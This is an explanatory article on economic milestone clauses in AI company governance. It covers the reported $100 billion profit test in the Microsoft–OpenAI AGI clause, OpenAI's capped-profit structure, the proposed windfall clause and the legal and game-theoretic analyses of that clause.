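# Economic milestone clauses in the governance of AI developers

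## What an economic milestone clause contains and what it is meant to do

An economic milestone clause is a term in a contract, company charter or licence that changes the parties' rights when a company reaches a stated financial threshold, such as a level of revenue, profit, investor return or market value. Developers of artificial intelligence and their backers have used such clauses to settle who may use a model, who shares in the profits and who elects the directors. The best-known was in the partnership between OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft, a large early investor in it. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which gives an accountant or a judge little to measure. *Tracking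 the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by the news outlet The Information that the two companies had agreed on a financial definition in 2023. Under their contract, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

### The six parts of a clause

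Anyone drafting an economic milestone clause has to decide what to measure, what amount is enough to meet the milestone, what period applies, who determines whether it has been met, what changes once it has, and how to resolve disputes.

The amount, or threshold, gets the headlines, but it means little without the quantity being measured and the period. When news of the $100 billion test broke, a commentator in Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that the figure meant annual profit, while admitting that the original article was behind a paywall. In the account that Willison quotes, the figure is a total. A company earning a steady $10 billion a year would reach a total of $100 billion in ten years but would never meet an annual threshold of $100 billion.

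Even when the periods are short, whether a company meets a profit threshold can depend on which period is measured. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its operating loss for the first half of the year was $693 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. A clause that required one profitable quarter would have taken effect in the summer, but one that required a profitable half-year would not. Drafters must also decide whether the old arrangement returns if the company later falls below the threshold.

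Reaching the threshold may not be enough to make the clause take effect. The trigger, which is the whole event that does so, often includes a determination, meaning a formal finding by whoever the clause names. If the parties measure last year's audited sales, the determination is close to clerical. If they measure what a system will be able to earn in future, as in the reported OpenAI test, someone has to judge a forecast. Who does so matters a great deal, because OpenAI would gain from an early finding and Microsoft from a late one. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

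Reaching the milestone can end a licence, create a right to appoint directors, trigger a fee, or stop payments. The change may be automatic or depend on someone's decision. Under Anthropic's listing documents, for example, the board may choose whether to add up to another 2% to the holdings of a subsidiary with a public benefit purpose with each successive 50% rise in the share price, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

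The last part of the clause covers disputes. The parties can agree to send disagreements about accounts to an independent accountant, and disagreements about what an AI system can do to a panel of specialists. If they name no one, their only recourse is the courts. This part should also include a right to inspect the books, because usually only one side holds them.

### Which money counts

An invented case shows how much depends on which quantity a clause measures. Suppose a contract ends a partner's exclusive rights once a developer reaches "$10 billion", with no further definition. In one year, the developer sells $12 billion of AI services. It pays 20% of those sales to a cloud company, a contractual arrangement called a revenue share. Its other costs are $15 billion, and its sales in the last month of the year are $1.1 billion.

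| Measure | Working | Result | Reaches $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | all sales in the year | $12.0 billion | Yes |
| Run rate | $1.1 billion × 12 | $13.2 billion | Yes |
| Net revenue | $12.0 billion − $2.4 billion | $9.6 billion | No |
| Profit | $9.6 billion − $15.0 billion | −$5.4 billion | No |

The developer would argue for one of the upper two rows and the partner for one of the lower two. The gap between them is substantial. If the other costs stayed at $15 billion, the developer would need sales of $31.25 billion to make a profit of $10 billion.

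Revenue is what a company earns from sales before it subtracts its costs. Gross revenue counts everything customers pay, while net revenue leaves out a partner's share. Companies have some room to choose between them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic regards itself as the principal in the sale, the party responsible for delivering the product, so it records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

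OpenAI's revenue figure mixes gross and net reporting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue to Microsoft and reports the number before that deduction, but for sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud it counts only the 20% that it receives. A contract that just says "revenue" therefore depends on earlier accounting decisions. Estimates of how much these decisions change the figures rest on unnamed sources. One told Axios that net reporting would lower Anthropic's figure by about 6% to 10%. Another told Semafor that gross reporting would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's annualized revenue. Differences of that size would not get a company over a threshold if it were far below it, but they could easily decide a close case.

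A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a yearly figure. According to The Decoder, both companies multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12. The result is a projection, and for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the revenue already booked. In a November 2026 filing, Anthropic put its run rate at $81 billion and warned that growth might slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). Its actual revenue for the first nine months of the year was about $33 billion. A run rate can also fall within weeks. If the invented developer sold $0.8 billion in the following month, its run rate would drop to $9.6 billion, below the threshold it had just passed.

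Whether a company has made a profit depends on which costs are counted. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million, which covers selling and running its models. Its net loss, which also includes financing items, was $80.7 billion. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of that to a charge on convertible notes (debt that later turns into shares) and other financial instruments. The notes became worth more as investors valued Anthropic more highly, and the company had to book the increase as a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, puts cash flow over the same six months at positive $3.9 billion. Under a clause that didn't define profit, the same half-year could therefore have counted as a gain, a modest loss or a very large one.

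Cumulative profit is the running total of profit from a stated starting date. The drafters have to say whether losses are subtracted. If they are, the invented developer starts at minus $5.4 billion and needs $15.4 billion of later profit to reach $10 billion. If only profitable years count, it needs $10 billion.

Investor return measures what an investor gets back compared with what it put in. The money can come from a share of profits or from selling the stake, so a return threshold need not track the company's own accounts. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, roughly seven times the amount invested.

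Market value is the price of one share times the number of shares. For a company not yet on a stock exchange, the price usually comes from the latest round of fundraising. OpenAI said in October 2025 that Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion, which puts the whole company at about $500 billion. By March 2026 the valuation was around $852 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks*. Yet The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, an article on the $100 billion test, had reported that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. A company can thus reach a market value threshold years before a profit threshold, because market value reflects what investors expect.

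### Four aims

One aim is to pay investors enough to attract them and no more. Training advanced models takes more capital than donors are likely to give, and investors want a reward for the risk of losing everything. A return cap limits what an investor may receive, either to a multiple of the investment or to a fixed sum, and any excess goes to someone else. The cap is hard to set in advance because one that is too low will not attract investors and one that is too high may never leave any excess. The proposed windfall clause addresses the same problem through a binding pledge by the developer to give away a rising share of extremely large profits.

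Other clauses keep a powerful technology out of the hands of a single commercial partner. In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The partner would help pay for the research and profit from products developed along the way, but would have no claim on the final system. A sum of money can mark the point at which the partner's rights end. This threshold can also protect the partner, since the developer cannot easily end those rights by declaring success too soon, and a higher threshold makes them last longer.

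Founders may also want control to pass to a body with a public mission as the company grows. They need freedom to act while the company is small and there is little power to guard, but growth raises the stakes and brings more pressure from shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors are legally required to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of financially disinterested trustees, which can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The investment site Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes those rights as growing over time towards that majority. Whether this amounts to control depends on the rest of the charter. The co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and thezvi argues that they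 and the employees can together overrule the trust.

The remaining aim is commercial. A developer that publishes a model may want students and small firms to use it freely, because they find faults, build tools and spread the technology, and because collecting small fees costs more than it brings in. It may not want to give the same free use to a large rival that builds a business on the model. A revenue threshold in the licence separates the two groups, using size as a rough stand-in for ability to pay. It also means that firms of nearly the same size can face very different terms. With a threshold of $10 million, a firm with sales of $9.9 million owes nothing and one with $10.1 million has to negotiate.

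### Why parties who disagree sign such terms

A developer and its backer often hold very different views of the future, but they can still reach a deal. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* gives the example of a builder who insists that he can finish an extension in two months and a customer who doubts it. They don't need to settle who is right if they can agree on what will follow if he finishes on time and what will follow if he doesn't.

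Both parties can expect to gain from a milestone clause if they disagree about how likely the milestone is. In an invented example, a developer believes it has a 40% chance of reaching a certain profit, and its partner puts the chance at 5%. If the developer reaches that profit, rights worth $20 billion return to it from the partner. The clause is therefore worth $8 billion to the developer (40% of $20 billion), while the partner expects it to cost $1 billion (5% of $20 billion). If the developer offers $4 billion of other benefits in exchange, it expects to gain $4 billion and the partner expects to gain $3 billion. If both had put the chance at 20%, the clause would have been worth $4 billion to the developer and cost the partner the same amount, so they could not both have gained from adding it.

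Choi (2017), in *Facilitating Mergers and Acquisitions with Earnouts and Purchase Price*, finds that payments of this sort can satisfy parties whose beliefs do not converge. Eliaz and Spiegler (2005), in *Speculative Contracts*, however, propose treating such contracts as bets and point out that the difference in beliefs may come from a bias such as over-optimism. On that view, the gains in the example are partly imaginary, because both sides expect to come out ahead and at least one has the odds wrong. The clause postpones their disagreement until the threshold comes near, when the side that stands to lose has a strong incentive to reopen the terms.

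Another explanation is that a developer knows more about its prospects than outsiders do and has an incentive to exaggerate them. Its promises are easier to believe if it accepts terms that reward it only when the promised results arrive. *The Ins and Outs of Earn-Outs* (De Rose, 2022) explains that buyers and sellers of companies use earn-outs, extra payments that depend on later performance, in much the same way.

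### Economic triggers and the alternatives

An economic trigger depends on an amount of money. A capability trigger depends on what a system can do, as in the 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, which became public as a trial exhibit. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A compute trigger depends on how much computation a developer uses, for instance to train a model. A date trigger depends only on the calendar, like the end of Microsoft's current licence to OpenAI's technology in 2032.

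Drafters can combine different types of triggers. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies also mixed types in the $100 billion test, which used an economic measure to answer a question about capability.

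## Limits on investor returns and pledges of extreme profits, 2019 to 2023

In 2019, OpenAI and a group of researchers in Oxford each devised a rule that made the distribution of profits from advanced AI depend on their size. OpenAI capped returns for everyone who invested in its new commercial arm. The researchers designed the windfall clause, a pledge that any developer could sign. Because both rules took effect only at sums far beyond what any AI company was then earning, they were easy to accept and hard to test.

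### How OpenAI LP worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and soon found that donations would not cover its plans. Its backers had endowed it with $1 billion, but it was competing with companies that owned large cloud businesses and did not have to pay market rates for computing (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). It also had to match their salaries, and it paid its research director more than $1.9 million in 2016. Elon Musk, the biggest initial donor, reduced his commitment in early 2018.

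In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise so much while still serving its mission. It therefore created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees became limited partners and could receive returns up to a cap. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company.

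Each limited partner negotiated its own cap on returns in advance. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the same stake would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the last $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI justified the high multiple by citing the risk its first investors were taking, and expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits, apparently referring to new investments. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 but was not part of the first round, and OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was.

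An investor can receive a larger payout under a lower multiple by investing more. A $10 million investment capped at 100 times can return up to $1 billion, while a $1 billion investment capped at 10 times can return up to $10 billion. As OpenAI raised larger sums, the total it might owe investors could grow even while the multiples fell.

The cap limited returns but did not guarantee any. All investors and employees signed agreements that the partnership's duty to OpenAI's Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on payouts. OpenAI did not yet know where the payouts would come from. It hoped to create safe AGI first and then work out how to earn a return.

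To check whether a partner had reached its cap, someone only had to add up what it had received and compare the total with the agreed maximum.

### The reported 20% increases

In 2023, The Economist reported that a rule change would raise OpenAI's cap on investor returns by 20% a year from 2025, and The Information gave the same account. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed this publicly. It did not mention such an increase in its 2019 announcement, although it reserved the right to change how the structure worked.

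A cap that grows by 20% a year doubles in about four years (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07) and grows about sixfold in ten (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.19). The investor who put in $10 million, whose cap started at $1 billion, could receive about $2.1 billion after four increases, $6.2 billion after ten and $38 billion after twenty.

There is a reasonable case for raising a cap over time, because a fixed multiple becomes less generous the longer investors wait. A return of 100 times the investment equals about 58% a year over ten years, but only about 17% a year over thirty. OpenAI had told investors that the wait might be long.

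If the caps rose by 20% a year, an investor that was still below its cap and whose total payouts grew by 15% a year would never reach it. The nonprofit would receive no excess from that investor, however large the payouts became. The increases had little or no time to take effect, because OpenAI removed the caps in its recapitalisation of October 2025.

### Too high or too low?

When OpenAI announced the cap, critics commonly complained that it was too high to matter. TechCrunch reported concern that the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have achieved many of the same goals. It also noted that OpenAI had promised in 2015 to do research free from any need to generate a financial return, and that this need would now influence its decisions.

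OpenAI defended letting its first investors earn up to 100 times their investment. It argued that they were taking an unusual risk, and that AGI would create so much value that even returns that high would be a small part of it. It told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity.

The second reply holds only if OpenAI builds AGI and earns enormous sums from it. Suppose instead that the company does very well on a smaller scale, and the $10 million stake earns $500 million, or 50 times the investment. With a cap of 100 times, the investor keeps everything. With a cap of 20 times, the investor keeps $200 million and the nonprofit gets $300 million. The critics' lower multiples would have mattered most in this middle case, which OpenAI did not address in its reply.

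Once OpenAI's valuation had risen, some people made the opposite complaint, that the cap was too low. If the company was worth $3 billion when the first investors bought in, a stake that kept its percentage of the company would be worth 100 times as much at a valuation of $300 billion, which OpenAI passed in 2025. On this view, the earliest investors had nothing more to gain from the company's growth, and later investors, whose returns were capped at much smaller multiples, could expect to reach the same position sooner.

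However, the cap limited what investors received, not how much their stakes were worth, and a loss-making company had no profits to distribute. New share issues would also have reduced the first investors' percentage, so the company would have had to be worth more than $300 billion before they reached the limit. Reaching it would have meant the cap was working as intended, since money would then start to flow to the nonprofit. The complaint is stronger as a prediction about fundraising, because people who expect a company to keep growing will be reluctant to buy a stake with capped returns.

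The rise in valuation also weakens the original complaint. A limit that looked purely nominal in 2019 was within sight six years later.

### The windfall clause

The windfall clause was meant for any company that might earn extreme profits from AI, whereas OpenAI's caps bound only its own investors and employees. Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, presented the clause in a June 2019 talk, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, 2019). He and colleagues then described it in a short paper with the same title (O'Keefe, Flynn et al., 2019) and in a full report that OpenAI helped to fund (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020).

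O'Keefe and colleagues use annual pre-tax profits of at least 1% of gross world product, the world's total economic output, as an indicative threshold for the windfall that a signatory promises to share. They were concerned that AI might put many people out of work while a few companies collected most of the gains. They wanted developers to sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits, because a company that expects a windfall has much more to lose by promising to share it.

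The report sets out six criteria for deciding how much a signatory should owe:

- Transparency: outsiders should find it easy to check whether the company has paid.
- Scale-sensitivity: the amount should depend on the size of the world economy.
- Adequacy: it should be large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivate the clause.
- Pre-windfall commitment: the company should owe small amounts as it approaches windfall profits, which tests the system while little is at stake and makes it harder to claim later that the promise was never serious.
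- Incentive alignment: the company should always be better off earning more.
- Competitiveness: signing should not leave it unable to compete with companies that have not signed.

O'Keefe and colleagues drew up an illustrative schedule to show that one formula could meet all six. It works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit within its bracket. The last column below is calculated from the rates and gives the total pledge for a company at the top of each bracket.

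| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit in this bracket | Total pledge at the top of the bracket, as a share of all profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.8% |

A company whose profit equals 2% of gross world product would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1% of gross world product. It would owe 1% of the next 0.9%, or 0.009% of gross world product, and 20% of the remaining 1%, or 0.2%. The total is 0.209% of gross world product, about a tenth of the company's profit.

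No technology company was close to paying anything. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of gross world product, which falls in the bracket where a company pays nothing. Saudi Aramco, the state-owned oil company, was the only firm whose estimated profits reached the second bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third.

Under the windfall clause's gradual rates, a company that has signed keeps at least half of every extra dollar of profit. An investor under OpenAI's caps keeps everything below the cap and nothing above it, so it has no financial reason to want further profits after reaching the cap. O'Keefe and colleagues considered caps on dividends as a variant of their proposal and cited OpenAI LP as a similar model. They thought caps would deal more directly with a few shareholders becoming extremely rich, but would create the awkward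 problem of shareholders who could never receive another dividend.

### Why the threshold grows with the world economy

A fixed sum would be simpler, but it could become badly outdated. The windfall clause is meant for a future in which AI may have made the economy much larger, so a profit that would be enormous today might then be fairly ordinary.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060. The OECD forecasts a gross world product of $268 trillion for that year (both figures are in 2010 dollars), so the profit is nearly 1.9% of the total and the company owes about $488 billion. If AI increased growth and the world economy reached $600 trillion, the same profit would be only 0.8% of the total. The company would then never enter the 20% bracket and would owe $44 billion, whereas with thresholds fixed in dollars it would owe the same amount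 in both cases.

A drawback in the second case is that the company's pledge shrinks if its own technology has made everyone richer, even though it earns just as much and some workers may still have lost their jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this because they are mainly concerned with one company's share of the world's income. The clause also needs an agreed estimate of the size of the world economy, and they suggest using one from a body such as the World Bank.

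### Why a company might sign

The pledge would be enormous if it came due, but a company that thinks this unlikely can regard it as cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, after which it would owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at about $649 million in 2019. That is roughly 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. They multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay, while the more usual method of dividing by 1.1 gives about $1.1 billion. Either figure would be ten times as high for a company with a 10% chance.

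In return, the company might gain the goodwill of employees, customers and governments. It might also reduce the risk that an angry public would demand heavy taxes or the seizure of its assets.

The low expected cost also matters legally. Directors of an American company have to act in its interests, and a shareholder might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should assess the promise as it looked when it was signed. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at only $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running such a small company, but nobody could have known in 2005 that the options would be worth so much.

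Governments could tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that this might be better overall, and would allow a well-designed tax to replace the pledge. They argue for the clause because it needs the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority, and because it could send money abroad, while taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them. They acknowledge that the clause shares out profits but leaves control of the technology with the company.

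Investors may prefer a developer that has not pledged to share extreme profits, and a less public-spirited company might then outcompete one that has made the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the pledge in shares, so that a signatory could still raise money by selling new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. They concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it would unavoidably create bad incentives.

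### A model of the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether companies in a dangerous race to build transformative AI would want to sign a windfall clause, and whether signing would make the race safer. They added this pledge to a model of the race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

Each company in the model has a capability, which is how fast it could go without taking precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding disaster. If there is a disaster, every company gets 0. If there isn't, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus a number called enmity, which measures how much a company minds a rival's victory. With an enmity of 0.5, losing to a rival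 is half as bad as disaster.

When the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader's best safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. It would like to be more careful, but the company behind it would then cut corners to overtake it.

The pledge adds two more numbers, the share of the prize that the winner gives away and donation enmity, which measures how much the companies dislike seeing the money go to the chosen causes instead of keeping it. Suppose that the winner must give away 70% and donation enmity is 0.3. Winning is then worth less and losing is less bad, because most of the prize goes to causes that both companies value fairly highly. The runner-up has less reason to take risks, so the leader can choose full safety. The leader's expected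 payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.79 and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.64, because they no longer face a 60% chance of ending up with nothing.

Companies do not always gain from signing a pledge. In the main case that Bova and colleagues examine, two companies with an enmity of 0.5 decide whether to sign before they know who is ahead. They will agree to give away the entire prize as long as their donation enmity, or dislike of the causes that would receive the money, is no higher than about 0.4. Above that level, they prefer to race without signing. The range of acceptable pledges widens as the race becomes more dangerous, for instance when more companies enter, because there is then more to gain from making it safe.

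A company that has signed a pledge might want to withdraw once it learns it is winning. Bova and colleagues find that the leader would often prefer a smaller pledge then, but would still usually prefer the original to none. When everyone knows who is ahead, all the companies would accept some pledge if donation enmity is 0.5 or less and the race is not already fully safe. They conclude that an early pledge is credible.

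That conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that there is only one winner, that the pledge takes effect only if every competitor has signed, that no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that a disaster hurts all of them equally. It also assumes that the winner will pay, although Bova and colleagues recognise that a company with a windfall might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings.

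The model also requires much larger pledges than O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the winner has to give away about 68% of the prize before full safety becomes its best choice. Under the 2020 schedule, a company with profits of 2% of gross world product gives away about 10%, which would raise the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.43. Even the schedule's maximum share, just under 47%, would raise it to only 0.65. It would therefore be considerably harder to persuade companies to sign the version of the clause that the model supports.

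*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* reaches the opposite conclusion about safety. It argues that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI companies by giving them more effective wealth and power than they would have under ordinary corporate governance, which could make the race worse. The strength of this objection depends on who decides how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving companies some influence over spending to win their support, which would increase the danger, though the outside reviews and legal duties they propose for whoever distributes the funds would reduce it.

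### Would a court enforce the pledge?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise would be binding in the United States. If the body that receives the money takes on duties in return, such as setting up charitable programmes, the clause is an ordinary contract. For cases where it gives nothing in return, they cite an influential summary of American contract law under which a promise to donate can still be binding.

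In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, law student John Bridge examines what a court would do under English law if a developer broke a binding windfall pledge. He argues that a developer on the verge of a windfall would usually find it cheaper to break the contract than to keep it. If it owed the $488 billion from the earlier example and saw a 40% chance that a court would make it pay, breaking the promise would have an expected cost of about $195 billion. The developer could then spend $290 billion on lawyers and still expect to come out ahead. Bridge admits that this kind of calculation leaves out the damage to the company's reputation and its relations with staff and governments.

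The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages. When a loss depends on something that might have happened, English courts estimate how likely it was, but they ignore possibilities that are only "remote speculation". A claim that one company is about to earn more than 1% of the world's output could easily seem that speculative until shortly before it came true. The developer would also hold most of the evidence. Bridge expects judges to be much less sceptical if the developer has already made the profits and refuses to pay, so his objection applies mainly to a developer that acts before it makes them.

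A court can also order someone to do what they promised, a remedy called specific performance. Bridge lists several reasons a court might refuse. It may consider damages adequate because the promise is only to pay money. It will not order specific performance if the other side gave nothing in return for the promise, or if obeying would force the developer to break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith.

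This last limit leaves a large gap. Bridge describes a major shareholder who privately believes that one part of the business has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, while hardly anyone else does. The shareholder pushes the developer to sell that part to a company that has not signed the clause. The buyer pays in its own shares, which go to the developer's shareholders. They would still benefit from a windfall, but the clause would not bind the company that earned it. To get an order for specific performance, the intended recipient would have to prove that the business was valuable enough to trigger the clause when it was sold, that the developer was at fault, and that the buyer had acted in bad faith.

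O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated sales of this kind and argued that the price would count towards the developer's profits, so a sale at full value would trigger the pledge anyway, and that directors who accepted less would breach their duty to shareholders. This argument works when everyone can see what the business is worth. Bridge's shareholder relies on a low price that looks reasonable to outsiders, and loses nothing because their shares in the buyer make up the difference. Bridge adds that real companies are not always rational, and that managers or shareholders in a hurry might take a large lump sum even if waiting would pay more.

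Bridge suggests some partial remedies. A panel of experts chosen in advance could estimate the damages in place of sceptical judges, although the developer would try to appoint sceptical experts. The contract could state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic possibility, but a court might strike this out as a penalty. He also recommends promising a special class of shares instead of money, because English courts are more willing to order delivery of something that can't be bought elsewhere. He doubts that any of this would stop a determined developer with good lawyers. He stresses that he may have made mistakes, and he shelved the project in 2023 without getting the barrister's opinion he thought it needed.

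The AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised a broader concern in 2020, which O'Keefe later published as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (Cullen, 2022). Leike imagines a company with annual profits of $11 trillion that would rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for one year. Whoever drafts the clause today might have $10 million to spend on making it watertight. The company could outspend the drafters by a million to one, and Leike doubts that any court case has been so unequal. He puts the ratio at less than a thousand to one in the English libel case that McDonald's brought against two campaigners.

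Leike says his numbers are made up, and they are too high for the 2020 schedule. In a world economy of $268 trillion, a company with profits of $11 trillion would owe about $1.7 trillion and would have no reason to spend more than that. Its spending advantage would still be about 170,000 to one. A better answer, from a reader of the post, is that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, spending another billion dollars helps very little. The recipients would also have much to gain from fighting back, if they could raise the money.

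O'Keefe was not convinced by the critique and proposed ways to help the recipients. He suggested that the clause name only one or a few recipients, because millions of beneficiaries would struggle to organise a lawsuit, and that the developer be required to pay their legal costs. His preferred solution is to turn the pledge into a security, a tradable financial asset, which he thinks would probably make it easier to enforce. These measures address Leike's concern about unequal resources better than Bridge's concern about early sales, because even a well-funded recipient would have to prove the value of technology that had not yet earned anything.

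No AI developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. The 2020 report named no signatory, and Bridge still described adoption as a future event.

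## The profit test in the Microsoft and OpenAI contract, 2019 to 2023

Unlike the windfall clause, the AGI clause in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI bound two real companies. It began in 2019 as a trigger based only on capability, and the companies added a financial test in 2023. Only the definition of AGI comes from the published contract. Other details come from executives who spoke publicly or whose messages became evidence in court. Accounts of the procedure, the $100 billion threshold and the consequences come mostly from journalists, who relied on unnamed sources and on documents they described but did not publish.

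### The 2019 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their partnership in July 2019 but did not disclose its exact terms. The contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping them. Hayden Field of The Verge reported that the contract is 36 pages long and includes a definition of AGI.

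The definition is almost the same as the one in OpenAI's Charter, but the Charter refers to "highly autonomous systems" and the contract, as techyes quotes it, to "a highly autonomous system". Read literally, the contract requires a single system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, while a collection of specialised systems might satisfy the Charter. Neither definition specifies how to measure "most" work. It could mean most occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and whether a system qualifies might depend on which measure is used.

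The licence covered technology short of AGI. OpenAI presented it as a way to pay for computing without building a product of its own, which would have changed its focus. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse any licence that went against its mission. By his account, the deal excluded AGI altogether.

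Microsoft's rights soon looked broader than that. In September 2020, after news that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced language model, Musk wrote that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Altman replied by text message the following month that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 to use in Microsoft's products but could still release its work itself. The message appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*.

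*OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, by Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, reports that by 2025 Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, and that the only risk to that access was a finding of AGI by OpenAI's board. The AGI exception had therefore become much more important since 2019, when it kept a hypothetical system out of a licence that OpenAI called optional. By 2025 it was OpenAI's one way to cut off its largest backer early.

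### Why both sides accepted the exception

OpenAI's founders had worried about who would control AGI before Microsoft invested. In September 2017, Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the company structure then under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Microsoft's investment raised the same problem, this time with a corporation instead of Musk. Excluding AGI from the licence let OpenAI accept the money and still promise, as Altman did in the announcement quoted by Fortune (2019), that AGI's economic benefits would be widely distributed.

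In his 2020 messages to Musk, Altman wrote that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get the money "with the least compromise".

Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a cloud customer and did not want a rival to have it. In 2016, OpenAI did its research on Amazon's cloud, where it got $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to Microsoft documents described by GeekWire. Microsoft then offered $60 million of computing for the same price. In 2017, Altman asked for computing that he valued at about $300 million at list prices. Microsoft's executives hesitated but feared that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon", according to their emails in The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not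 tell how OpenAI's research would help his company. Another executive, Harry Shum, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI.

A company that thinks AGI is far off gives up little by agreeing to forgo it. But the emails were written two years before the contract, so they show what Microsoft's executives thought of OpenAI's prospects but not what they thought of the clause.

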